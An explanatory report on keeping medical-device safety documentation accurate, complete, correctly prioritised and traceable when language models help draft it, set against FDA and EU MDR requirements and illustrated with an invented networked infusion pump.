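# Integrity of Regulatory Evidence When AI Helps Write Safety Documentation

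## Safety files and where a language model enters them

A safety file is the set of documents in which a manufacturer records how its product could hurt people, what it has done to address those dangers, and why it considers the remaining danger acceptable. Regulators use the file to decide whether the product may go on sale. In the United States, the maker of a medical device sends its file to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a premarket submission, which is an application to market the device. In the European Union, the manufacturer must keep technical documentation. For most classes of device, this documentation is assessed before sale by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to make such assessments.

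Manufacturers now write parts of these files with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text from a prompt and any documents supplied with it. *Potential to performance* (2025), a survey of more than 660 people in 60 countries by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society and the consultancy PwC, found that about 45% reported investment in AI for regulatory work. Half of the organisations that had adopted AI used it to draft submission documents and control their quality. The respondents included drug companies, and the drafting figure refers to the electronic format for drug applications, so the survey is better evidence about regulatory departments in general than about device files.

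The reviewer who receives a safety file cannot redo the work behind it. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's guidance on security in premarket submissions, does not require manufacturers to hand over source code, and no document fully conveys the meetings in which engineers decided which attacks to take seriously. The reviewer judges the device largely from the manufacturer's record of its own analysis. Some outside checks exist. For example, FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) explains that reviewers compare a manufacturer's safety arguments with data from pumps already in use, but a new feature may not have such data yet.

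FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), a letter to manufacturers, describes contract laboratories that fabricated test data or copied them from other submissions. FDA cannot rely on such data to authorise a device, and their presence casts doubt on the whole file. The agency holds the manufacturer responsible for the truth of everything it submits, including work done by outside laboratories. FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* includes cybersecurity testing in the duty to verify, and names two Chinese laboratories whose studies the agency will reject in full until they address its concerns. An LLM can cause a similar problem without anyone being dishonest. If a generated paragraph turns out to be false and no one had compared it with its source, a reviewer has reason to doubt the paragraphs around it, including the sound ones.

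### A pump on a hospital network

An infusion pump delivers fluids, usually drugs, into a patient at a controlled rate. The example from here on is an invented pump with ordinary parts. It stands at the bedside and connects to the hospital's Wi-Fi. Its alarm sounds when something goes wrong with the infusion, such as a blocked line (an occlusion). A drug-library server sends it the drug library, a table of drugs with dosing limits, so that the pump can warn a nurse who types 50 instead of 5. An update service delivers new software from the manufacturer. The pump's security analysis has produced ten findings. Each finding is one threat, vulnerability or hazard that the file records with its score and treatment.

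Such a pump is hard to secure because it is connected to a network. *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* (O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that hospital staff can program many models remotely over the wireless network. An intruder might do the same and give a patient the wrong dose. Most wireless pumps also come with a default maintenance passcode, which a hospital may never change, and ordinary malware protection can interfere with the pump's operation.

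Accidents can do the same damage as an attacker. The hazards FDA lists for pumps include a wrong drug library, a software update that nobody installed and an alarm with incorrect thresholds. FDA's cybersecurity guidance also includes hospital networks and update servers in the "medical device system", so the analysis has to cover the drug-library server and the update service as well as the pump.

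### From parts list to safety case

The file for this pump contains several documents, and each supplies material for the next. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a device's software components and their dependencies. FDA wants the manufacturer to state whether each component's supplier still maintains it and when support will end, and to identify every known vulnerability. Suppose the pump's SBOM lists an open-source library that handles network connections and has a known flaw.

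That flaw goes into the threat model, a structured account of how someone could attack the system, what harm could follow and what counters it. MITRE's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), which FDA funded, organizes the work around four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail or be attacked, how to respond to each problem, and whether the analysis was good enough. In practice engineers often diagram the data flows between pump, servers and users, then ask how each flow could fail. They also have to write down their assumptions, and FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay anything that crosses it. On such a network, the flawed library could let an attacker change the drug library on its way to the pump and raise the maximum dose of an opioid. The pump would then accept a mistyped entry that it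 should have refused.

In the risk assessment, the manufacturer grades this threat and decides what to do about it. FDA recommends separate assessments for safety and security. Safety engineers can use a part's past record to estimate how often it will break. Past records do not show how likely an attack is, so the security assessment uses exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use the vulnerability. The manufacturer scores each risk before and after applying controls and compares the scores with its criteria for acceptable risk. FDA says that exploitability tends to rise over the life of a device. If a penetration tester (someone hired to attack the device) succeeds today, real attackers will probably find it easier in later years.

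Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has applied its controls. Here the manufacturer might digitally sign every drug library and design the pump to reject any library without a valid signature. A test confirms that the pump rejects an altered file. Someone could still steal the signing key, and a pharmacist with proper access could still enter a wrong limit. The manufacturer has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, and it has to tell the hospital about any of that risk it passes on to it.

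All of this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. FDA recommends one for infusion pumps and divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. The claim might be that the pump applies only dosing limits that the hospital pharmacy has approved. The argument is that the signature check covers every route by which a library can reach the pump, and the evidence is the test report and the relevant entries in the threat model. FDA also suggests a separate argument that the hazard analysis itself is complete. This is sensible because an omission early in the analysis doesn't show in the finished safety case. If the SBOM had omitted the flawed library, the engineers might never have considered or scored the threat, and the safety case would have looked just as complete.

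### Supplied text, retrieved text and fluent prose

An LLM generates text a small piece at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the prompt, any documents, and its own output so far. Supplied text is whatever a user or program places in the prompt. Retrieved text comes from software that searches a document store for passages resembling the question and adds the best matches to the prompt. When the model runs its own searches, the results are added in the same way. Relevant passages make accurate statements much more likely, but the model can still write sentences that aren't based on them, and it can fill gaps from patterns in its training data. If published descriptions of pumps often mention encrypted connections, the model can easily produce a sentence about encryption, whether or not the pump being documented encrypts anything. The sentence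 will also read well, because the model learned from a great deal of competent prose. Someone therefore has to open the source document and check that it supports the sentence, even when there is a citation, because the model can generate citations by the same process.

Devices are a difficult case for language models because many of the relevant facts are private. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public training data are unlikely to contain a company's own requirements, test reports and complaint records. Without them, a model may produce plausible statements that are only weakly supported. The paper therefore recommends that retrieval return each document's identity, version and section along with its text. This is not common practice in research. Of the 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering covered by the review,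 38 relied mainly on the wording of the prompt and only 15 mainly on retrieval from stored documents.

### Where the model enters

Gangopadhyay and colleagues work through their own pump example, in which a software change alters how the pump detects a blocked line and when the alarm sounds. A retrieval step gathers the requirements, earlier failure analyses, test evidence and complaints. The model then proposes an entry stating that a late alarm may leave the patient with too little of the drug while nobody responds. The entry includes the assumption that staff rely on the alarm as their main signal, and a warning that an existing hazard entry may already cover the same problem. The model's text remains a candidate until an engineer reads the sources, merges the new entry with the old one and records why. This is a proposal for how the work should be done, and a manufacturer could instead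 paste a test report into a chat window and copy out the answer.

In either case the model can enter the file through six kinds of work.

| Work | What the model receives | What passes into the file |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sources | SBOM, design documents, test reports, vulnerability notices, complaints | Extracted facts, such as component versions and data flows |
| Proposing threats or hazards | Device description, diagrams, earlier analyses | Candidate findings with causes and possible controls |
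| Scoring | A finding, the scoring rules, facts about exposure and controls | Grades for exploitability and harm, and so a place in the ranking |
| Summarising | The findings and the reports behind them | A shorter account for managers and reviewers |
| Drafting arguments | Claims to establish, the available evidence, often a template | Safety case text that joins evidence to claims |
| Checking consistency | Two or more drafts or finished documents | Corrections, where someone acts on the discrepancies the model lists |

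Mistakes the model makes when reading source documents affect the most later steps. If it drops a component from the SBOM, nobody at a later step has a reason to look for it. When the model proposes twelve threats, an engineer can judge them fairly quickly but has to think afresh to notice that a thirteenth is missing. A risk score is easily separated from the reasons for it, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that a generated score without its assumptions may mislead reviewers. Summaries are risky because busy people may read nothing else. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports that Sebastian Fischer of the notified body TÜV SÜD insisted at a conference panel that people must make the decisions, using the actual documentation rather than an AI summary.

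Consistency checking can still do harm even though the model's list of inconsistencies need not go into the file, because an empty list can lead people to stop looking. The model can also criticize the safety case by proposing defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if they were true. Assessors have similar tools. According to Al-Faruque, TÜV SÜD uses an in-house AI system to check files for completeness and compare blocks of text, so one model may help write a file that another helps assess.

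### Four properties of integrity

FDA defines integrity, for data and software, as being accurate, complete, and free of improper or malicious modification. This is a good start for a file that a model helped to write, but it does not cover how the file ranks its risks or require that its statements be traceable. Integrity in such a file means four things, none of which is guaranteed by the other three: claims are true to their sources, nothing material is missing, priorities follow from the evidence, and a reader can trace each claim back to its source.

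Suppose the pump's summary states that the pump checks the signature on every drug library it receives, but the test report covers only libraries that arrive over Wi-Fi and does not mention those that a technician loads by cable. The summary's statement is an unsupported claim, meaning one that its cited or supplied sources do not support. It may still be true. A claim can also match its source and be false because the test was bad, but that is a fault in the evidence and needs a different check.

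Omissions are harder to see. One finding describes an attacker who floods the network so that the pump's alarm never reaches the nurses' station. While condensing the file, the model merges this finding into a general entry on network outages that doesn't mention the alarm. Every remaining sentence is correct, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong. The omission is material because it could change a decision about the device.

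A safety file can rank attacks wrongly even when it describes them accurately and completely. Suppose a tester on the hospital network got the update service to install an old, vulnerable version of a pump's software. Another attack requires someone to open the pump's casing with tools. The consequences for the patient are the same, but the file ranks the casing attack higher because an old email among the model's inputs described it as critical. That email is an example of input contamination, which is material in the inputs, planted or accidental, that changes the output without being valid evidence. The manufacturer may then work on the casing and leave the update service unfixed.

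Tracing a claim to its source depends on provenance, the record of where the claim came from, which version of which source supports it, and who or what changed it. The pump's file gives the maximum time between a blockage and the alarm. The test report has two versions, one from before a software change and one from after, and nobody recorded which one the model received. The figure may well be right, but the manufacturer cannot show that it is. When the alarm software changes again, the manufacturer's engineers will not know which statements in the file to revise.

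## What FDA and EU regulators expect the file to show

FDA and the European Union both want a manufacturer to show how it found a device's security risks, what it did about them and what evidence it has that its controls work. FDA describes the documents it wants in detail, mostly as recommendations. The EU puts broad requirements into law, and notified bodies have worked out in practice how much proof they need. A manufacturer that sells the infusion pump in both markets has to meet both regulators' expectations, which are the same whether a person or a model drafts the text.

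### FDA's security risk management report

FDA recommends that the manufacturer collect its security analysis in a security risk management report. The report should include the pump's threat model, cybersecurity risk assessment and SBOM, along with the support information for each software component. It should also include an assessment of each known vulnerability and of unresolved anomalies, which are defects the manufacturer has decided not to fix. The manufacturer should summarise how it evaluated risks, describe what it did to reduce them and state its conclusion about the residual risk. FDA points to the industry documents AAMI TIR57 and ANSI/AAMI SW96 for details.

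Unresolved anomalies are on the list because an attacker can make a defect more serious. Suppose a malformed message occasionally makes the pump's alarm software restart. If this happens by accident once every few months, the manufacturer might reasonably accept it as a software fault. But an attacker who works out which message causes the restart can send it repeatedly. If a model copies the grade "low" from the ordinary bug list into the security assessment, it is using a rating that didn't take attackers into account.

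The threat model should identify risks and mitigations across the whole system and inform the risk scores before and after mitigation. For the drug library, it should describe the attack with and without digital signatures, because the difference is the benefit the manufacturer claims for the signatures.

FDA also wants the threat model to state its assumptions about the system and the hospital environment. Manufacturers can't foresee every hospital's network, so FDA suggests controlling risks for the least secure configuration they expect. Assumptions are easy to miss in generated text because they can read like product descriptions. For example, "The pumps run on a separate network segment" is an assumption if some hospitals don't separate their pumps, and any risk score that relies on it is too low.

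The threat model should cover the supply chain, manufacturing, deployment, connection to other devices, maintenance, updates and decommissioning. FDA asks for this because a traditional safety assessment might overlook risks at these stages. For example, a hospital might sell an old pump with the Wi-Fi password still in its memory. An AI model given only documents about the pump's daily use is unlikely to identify that threat. FDA accepts various methods of threat modelling, but the manufacturer should explain its choice.

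Along with the results of the risk assessment, FDA asks the manufacturer to explain how it scored each risk before and after mitigation, which scores it accepts, and how it transfers security risks to the separate safety assessment. This transfer is important for the pump because a security engineer can judge how easily someone could alter a drug library, but a clinician has to judge what the wrong dose would do. When estimating exploitability before sale, the manufacturer can assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a milder estimate that will hold for the life of the device. FDA is stricter about vulnerabilities in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. Attackers already use these, so the manufacturer should design them out.

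A reviewer who has the method can rescore a few findings. If a model graded the pump's ten findings from a loosely worded prompt, the manufacturer can disclose only the grades, because it has no real method.

FDA wants a penetration test report to give the testers' expertise and their independence from the developers, the scope and duration of the test, the methods, and the results. If an outside company did the testing, the manufacturer should submit that company's original report and add its own assessment of each finding. The reviewer can then catch a bad summary by comparing it with the original. If the manufacturer puts off a fix to a later release, it should say when that release will come and how long the update will take to reach devices.

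FDA also recommends at least four "views" of the security architecture, each with diagrams and explanatory text. One view shows the whole system and its connections, and another follows a software update from the manufacturer's server to the device. Others cover uses in which a security failure could affect safety, such as programming the pump or sounding an alarm. The multi-patient harm view covers attacks that could reach many devices at once. The drug-library server supplies every pump in the hospital, so one altered library could affect whole wards. An analysis that considers only one pump and one patient will miss this risk, even if everything in it is true. FDA notes that the risk assessment may have to treat multi-patient risks differently.

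FDA asks for traceability between the threat model, the risk assessment, the SBOM and the tests. For the flawed networking library, a reviewer should be able to start from the SBOM entry, find the threat of an altered drug library, see the scores before and after the manufacturer added signatures, and open the report of the test in which the pump rejected an altered file. FDA also recommends precise links from the parts of each architecture diagram to the related hazards, controls and tests, and links to the evidence for security claims and assumptions.

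Such links are good at exposing gaps. If the SBOM lists a vulnerable component that no threat refers to, either someone judged it harmless without recording why or everyone forgot it. The links are less good at exposing errors in what they connect. A model can fill a traceability table with real document numbers, but one of those documents may describe a test of a different software version.

The breadth of this documentation should grow with the device's cybersecurity risk, so a networked pump needs much more of it than a thermometer with no connections. FDA also says manufacturers shouldn't treat its table of recommended documents as merely a checklist. That mistake is easier with models, since they can put plausible text under every heading in a few minutes.

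### Recommendations and duties in US law

Most of what FDA asks for in the guidance is a recommendation, marked by the word "should," and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Congress set the binding duties in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, which has applied to premarket submissions since 29 March 2023.

The section covers "cyber devices", and the pump is clearly one. A cyber device includes software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly. It counts Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and even a USB port that only a service technician uses, whether or not the manufacturer meant the device to go online.

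Its manufacturer then has three main duties. First, it must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure, in which the company and the people who find a flaw arrange how to make it public. Second, it must design, develop and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. This includes patching known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a justified regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. Third, it must provide an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. Failure to meet the second duty is a prohibited act under the same law.

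None of these duties specifically requires a threat model, a scoring method or a traceability table. These documents still have some legal weight, because FDA tells manufacturers to consider the recommended documents and use them to demonstrate the reasonable assurance that the law requires. A company that leaves out the threat model has to demonstrate that assurance in some other way. Congress requires the SBOM itself, but FDA only recommends the support details for each component.

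A drafting error is more serious when it breaches a legal requirement than when it departs from a recommendation. If a model omits an open-source library while converting the parts list, the manufacturer may submit an SBOM that fails a legal requirement. If the model barely explains why the company chose its threat-modelling method, the company has not fully followed a recommendation, and FDA can ask for a fuller explanation.

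FDA treats a device as misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any particular. The labelling includes security instructions for hospitals, such as which network ports the pump uses and how to configure a firewall. Suppose a model adds a port that many published pump manuals list but this pump doesn't have. The hospital may open that port in its firewall unnecessarily, and the manufacturer has a false statement in its labelling as well as an error in its file.

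When a changed device needs a new submission, the amount of material depends on the change. For a new sterilisation method or casing material, which is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, FDA accepts a reference to the earlier plan with a summary of any changes to it. The manufacturer should also report whether the device currently has critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, and whether any such vulnerability has been fixed since the last authorisation. A model could easily write this short update from the old file, but that file contains nothing about vulnerabilities discovered after it was written.

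### Who vouches for a US submission

Infusion pumps normally reach the US market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.87(l), the submitter must include a statement that the file is truthful. FDA's *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement* supplies the wording. The signer certifies that they believe, "to the best of my knowledge", that all data and information in the notification are truthful and accurate and that "no material fact has been omitted". In a 2015 version of the form, FDA added that a responsible person of the submitting firm must sign, and not, for example, a consultant.

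The statement covers omissions as well as falsehoods, which is important when a model has condensed the material. For example, the merged entry on network outages in the pump's file leaves out a detail about the alarm. If that detail is material, the certification is wrong, even if the signer believes every word.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, the general law on false statements to the federal government, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme. The usual maximum prison sentence is five years. Someone who relied in good faith on a faulty summary would not normally violate this law, but good faith is harder to argue for someone who knew that nobody had compared the summary with the test reports.

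The rules for premarket approval (PMA), the route for most of the highest-risk devices, leave less room for innocent error. Lexaris reproduces their definition of a "statement of material fact". Under that definition, a false claim, or an omission that would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion about safety or effectiveness, may count as a false statement even if nobody intended to mislead. FDA can deny approval on that ground. A sentence fabricated by a model fits this definition well, since it can enter the file without anyone intending to mislead.

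### What EU law requires

The EU equivalent is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which binds manufacturers directly in every member state. Annex I contains the general safety and performance requirements. Its section 3 requires manufacturers to set up, document and maintain a risk management system and to keep updating it throughout the life of the device. They must write a plan for each device, identify its known and foreseeable hazards, and estimate and control the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also revise the controls if experience after sale shows this is necessary.

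The European Union's security provisions are brief. Section 17.2 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management (including information security), and verification and validation. Section 17.4 requires them to set out the minimum hardware, network characteristics and IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access, that the software needs to run as intended. Section 18.8 requires the device itself to protect as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended.

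Section 17.4 requires the pump's manufacturer to tell the hospital what kind of network it has to provide, and section 18.8 requires the pump to have some protection of its own. Neither section uses the terms "threat model" or "software bill of materials", so the manufacturer has to look elsewhere for methods that will satisfy these requirements.

The European Union requires the manufacturer to present the technical documentation set out in Annex II in a clear, organised, readily searchable and unambiguous way. It starts with a description of the device, the information supplied to users, and details of design and manufacture. The manufacturer then shows how the device meets each applicable requirement of Annex I, analyses the device's benefits and risks, and reports the results of verification and validation. Annex III covers plans for surveillance after sale.

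A notified body may not read all of a manufacturer's files before the devices are sold. For class IIb, which includes many infusion pumps, the MDR requires it to assess at least one representative device in each generic group. The manufacturer still needs complete documentation for the others. If an AI model helped write a file outside the sample, the company's own check may be the only review of that file before the device reaches patients.

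### What notified bodies look for

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of member state representatives, has endorsed more detailed advice on security. MDCG's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), revised in July 2020, is not legally binding. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-16* (2026), a consultancy's summary, says the guidance treats security as part of safety and risk management. Under the guidance, manufacturers should design appropriate controls, state the secure operating environment and verify that the controls work. After release, they should monitor vulnerabilities and give users enough information to keep the device secure.

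Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, gives manufacturers more practical detail in its *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026), which its members compiled from more than twenty of their own guides. The guidance has no legal force, and each notified body can ask for additional information, but it shows what notified body assessors find wrong with these files.

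A language model could easily introduce several of the common faults. Team-NB lists inconsistent descriptions and missing information among the main causes of delay, and notes that manufacturers often word the intended use differently in different documents. It advises them to state the intended use only where they have to. Because a model tends to rephrase, it might describe the pump as suitable for "hospital patients" in one document and "adult inpatients" in another, and the notified body would then have to ask whether the evidence must cover children.

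Notified bodies also want complete sources. Team-NB considers abbreviated or partial test reports unacceptable and asks manufacturers to link their test protocols and reports to the numbered risks they address. One common fault is a risk management file that doesn't distinguish records showing that the manufacturer built a control from records showing that the control works. For the pump's signature check, a code review might establish that the feature exists, while the test with an altered library establishes that it stops the attack. A generated sentence such as "signature verification was implemented and verified" obscures which record supports which claim.

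Another fault is naming the instructions for use as a control without explaining what they tell the user. If the pump's file relies on a warning to check the dose limits, the manufacturer should identify the warning and show through usability work that nurses understand it and that it works.

For cybersecurity, Team-NB expects a security risk management plan and assessment, controls that the manufacturer has turned into requirements and tested, and a description of how the manufacturer monitors threats. It also asks for a table listing the name, version and maker of each third-party software item. That table and FDA's SBOM draw on the same facts, so the manufacturer should produce both from one controlled list. If a model writes each from a different engineering document, the two regulators may receive different accounts of the same pump's software.

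The treatment of risk differs more. Team-NB asks manufacturers to categorise at least the probability and severity of harm, whereas FDA wants them to base security risk on exploitability. The two approaches are compatible, since the EU file also contains a security assessment. But a manufacturer shouldn't let a model turn "easy to exploit" into "frequent" to fill a column, because how easily someone could attack the update service is a separate question from how often patients will come to harm.

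Team-NB also warns against using a number or a colour to decide which risks are acceptable. It reads the MDR as requiring the manufacturer to decide on each risk individually, using criteria set in advance. It asks for evidence that the risk management team is suitably qualified and includes a clinical expert. The team can consult a model's ranking, but a spreadsheet of generated scores with every acceptable risk in green meets neither expectation.

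### The declaration and the people behind it

In the EU, the manufacturer takes formal responsibility through the declaration of conformity, which under Article 19 covers compliance with the MDR and all other EU law that applies to the device. Under Annex IV, the declaration must include a statement that the manufacturer issues it under its sole responsibility, along with the name, function and signature of the person who signs. Team-NB asks for a draft declaration for a device's first MDR certification and a signed one if the device already has its certificate. A European manufacturer normally signs after the notified body has finished its review, whereas an American signer vouches for the file before FDA reviews it.

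The American signer certifies a belief about the submitted information, while the European signer declares on the manufacturer's behalf that the device conforms to the law. A false sentence in the pump's file weakens the evidence for the European declaration but doesn't necessarily make it false, because the device may still conform. The manufacturer has a separate duty to keep proper technical documentation.

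Article 15 also requires manufacturers to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance within their organisation. This person must have either a relevant degree and a year's professional experience or four years' experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for devices. Micro and small enterprises may use someone outside the company who is permanently and continuously available to them. The person must ensure that the company checks the conformity of devices before release, and that it draws up the technical documentation and the declaration and keeps them up to date. The manufacturer may not disadvantage the person for doing the job properly, which could matter if they hold up a release because nobody has checked the model's work.

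Article 15 puts a qualified human in charge of making sure the file exists and is current. It does not require that employee to read every sentence or shift the manufacturer's liability onto them. The table compares the main FDA and EU documents.

| Document | Legal force | Who assesses it | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: threat model, risk assessment and traceability | Recommended by FDA; can help show compliance with section 524B | FDA | Manufacturer |
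| US: SBOM and plan for vulnerabilities after sale | Required by section 524B for cyber devices | FDA | Manufacturer that makes the submission |
| US: truthful-and-accurate statement | Required by 21 CFR 807.87(l) for a 510(k) | FDA | Submitting firm and the responsible person who signs |
| EU: technical documentation | Required by the MDR, Annexes II and III | Notified body for most classes, sometimes by sample | Manufacturer; the person responsible for regulatory compliance ensures it is complete and current |
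| EU: MDCG cybersecurity guidance | Not binding | Notified bodies can use it when they assess the file | Manufacturer, for meeting the MDR itself |
| EU: declaration of conformity | Required by the MDR, Article 19 and Annex IV | Notified body sees a draft at first certification | Manufacturer; a named person signs for it |

### Changes to the EU rules

The MDR is under revision. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that the European Commission plans to adapt the surveillance of devices to their risk, and that notified bodies want changes to the plan. Their proposals, dated 30 June 2026 (Team-NB, 2026), would let a notified body adjust how closely and how often it checks a manufacturer, based partly on what it finds in the technical documentation. Under such a system, unsupported claims in the pump's file could bring the company closer scrutiny for years after certification.

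The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will add duties for some devices that contain AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, a notice about Team-NB's position on the Act, these were due to apply from August 2027. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Using a model to help write the risk assessment for a pump that contains no AI does not bring the pump under these duties.

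### AI-drafted files and disclosure

In its February 2026 guidance, FDA mentions AI only as something a device may contain. It does not forbid AI-drafted files or ask manufacturers to declare them. Section 524B does not require manufacturers to declare them either. A discussion paper that FDA published in August 2026 is about devices containing generative AI, not about using AI to draft files.

The closest thing to a disclosure rule is a footnote about security testing, in which FDA suggests that manufacturers give the name, version and settings of their testing tools. If engineers had a model search the pump's code for vulnerabilities, they could reasonably treat the model as a testing tool and name it. If the model also wrote the summary of the results, the footnote would not cover that work. Separately, the manufacturer may have to validate the model as software in its quality system,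 whether or not it tells the reviewer about the model.

European notified bodies have not issued a position through Team-NB specifically on files drafted with AI. No title in Team-NB's list of position papers up to 30 June 2026 concerns the subject. The list does include a questionnaire for manufacturers of devices that contain AI, and *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which covers that law and the designation of notified bodies under it. The risk management, software and cybersecurity parts of Team-NB's guidance on technical documentation also treat AI only as a feature of the device. Team-NB asks manufacturers to describe the tools and settings of their software development environment, but this request concerns how they built the software.

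Individual experts have gone further. At the conference panel that Al-Faruque covered, an audience member asked who would be legally responsible if a manufacturer's AI-generated documents contained an error, the notified body missed it, the device went on sale and something bad happened. The lawyer Erik Vollebregt answered that responsibility lay, as it always had, with the human who decided what went into the submission. Tom Patten of the notified body GMED pointed to Article 10 of the MDR, which requires manufacturers to confirm that their documentation is accurate. Both gave their own views, but their answers fit how the MDR assigns responsibility.

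A manufacturer can still choose to disclose its use of AI. A general notice that "AI tools assisted in preparing this submission" would be of little use, because the reviewer couldn't tell which statements came from the model or whether anyone had checked them. A more helpful disclosure would name the model and its version, list the documents it received for each part of the file, and identify the person who compared the result with those documents. But because no rule requires this, a company that does it may invite questions that a less open competitor avoids.

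## Approving the model as a tool in the quality system

Before anyone uses a language model on the pump's file, the manufacturer has to decide whether the model is part of its quality management system (QMS), the controlled procedures and records under which it designs, makes and monitors its devices. If it is, the manufacturer must validate the model, which means gathering evidence that it is fit for its intended use. Since 2 February 2026, the US device rules in 21 CFR Part 820 have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device quality systems. Subclause 4.1.6 requires manufacturers to validate QMS software before first use and, where appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk.

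FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), reissued on 3 February to match the new rules, explains how to do this. The advice is not binding, although the duty to validate is. FDA says manufacturers can apply its method to AI tools, which Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software* lists among the clarifications in the 2025 version. But none of FDA's four long worked examples involves a language model, so a manufacturer has to reason from examples about more predictable software.

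### FDA's five steps

The method starts with intended use. FDA counts software as part of the QMS if it automates a quality process, maintains a quality record, or supports such work. The manufacturer must validate all of this software, though supporting software usually needs less effort. Email and accounting software do not need this validation. One product can have several intended uses. A spreadsheet that stores temperature readings from a production process may need little more than a check that it is installed correctly, but the manufacturer might have to test it further if a custom formula uses those readings to check whether the process is working.

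The manufacturer then asks what would happen if the software failed. FDA calls the process risk high if a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The failure need not be likely, since an event such as a power cut is foreseeable even if it is improbable. Human checks can lower the risk. In one example, software orders production materials and might deliver the wrong ones. The process risk is high if the software also checks the materials, but not if a qualified person checks them before use.

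The third step concerns changes. For a device with premarket approval, FDA wants a 30-day notice of a manufacturing change that could compromise safety, and other changes can usually go in an annual report. Neither applies to the example pump, which takes the 510(k) route, but its manufacturer must still consider whether a change to the model requires new tests.

Next the manufacturer chooses its assurance activities, the tests and other checks that give it confidence in the software. Testing can be scripted, where the tester follows written cases with expected results, or unscripted, where the tester explores the software or tries to trigger familiar failures. FDA suggests more rigour where the process risk is high but does not tie either method to a risk level. The manufacturer can also use the supplier's certificates and test results, and can test less where a later step would catch a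 failure.

Finally, the manufacturer records the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems and how it resolved them, who did the testing and when, and its conclusion that the software is acceptable. FDA prefers system logs to screenshots and paper copies. If the manufacturer keeps this evidence electronically, it must generally follow 21 CFR Part 11, the agency's rules for trustworthy electronic records and signatures.

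### One model, three uses

Suppose the pump's engineers use a single model through a supplier's online service. In a threat-modelling meeting, they ask it for possible attacks and write down only the ideas they decide to pursue. Because the model supports a quality process, identifying threats, it would be safer for the manufacturer to treat it as low-risk supporting software than to argue that it is not QMS software. The manufacturer could make that argument, since FDA reasons the same way about an off-the-shelf debugging tool that a programmer uses while writing quality software but that is not integrated with the QMS. But keeping a short record takes little effort. The low rating holds only if the engineers also work through the data flows themselves.

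The engineers might also have the model write rows straight into the risk file, each with a threat, its cause, the possible harm and a proposed control. The model is then clearly QMS software, because the risk file is a quality record, but the level of risk is harder to settle. If an engineer compares every row with its sources before approving it, the manufacturer can cite FDA's materials example to argue that the process risk is not high. But the engineer has no list that would show a row is missing, whereas a person checking a delivery can compare it with the order. FDA also gives an example of reporting software that does not pose a high process risk, but only because nobody in the example uses the reports to make quality decisions, which engineers do with a risk file.

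The required assurance rises most when the model assigns scores, because the manufacturer uses the scores to help decide which findings to fix. FDA generally considers the process risk high when software determines, with little or no human review, whether a product or process is acceptable. FDA puts software that automates an existing calculation in the lower-risk group. That description would cover a program that applies the formula of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of graded judgements into a severity score from 0 to 10, but not a model that makes the judgements. A manufacturer can more easily defend the lower classification if an engineer grades each finding first and uses the model only to look for disagreements.

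| Use | Tests before approval | What the record should include | What would call for more assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting threats in a meeting | Supplier check and a short exploratory test | Permitted use and the reason for the low rating | Engineers copy the suggestions into the file |
| Writing rows in the risk file | Scripted cases that test for false statements and omissions, with repeated runs | Result of every case, including failures | Engineers check only a sample of the rows |
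| Assigning scores | Scripted cases near the limit of acceptable risk, with more runs and independent approval of the plan | Detailed results, how much the scores varied, and a signed approval | The scores go into the file without an engineer's own grade |

The manufacturer's procedure has to name the approved tasks rather than approve "the model" in general, because all three uses can take place in the same chat window. Staff need to know that permission to brainstorm does not extend to scoring.

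### Why a language model is hard to validate

Most conventional software gives the same output for the same input, so a single passed test is informative. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same SBOM and instructions can produce a complete set of rows in one run and an incomplete set in the next. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but an online model's output may still vary slightly because of how the supplier's computers process requests.

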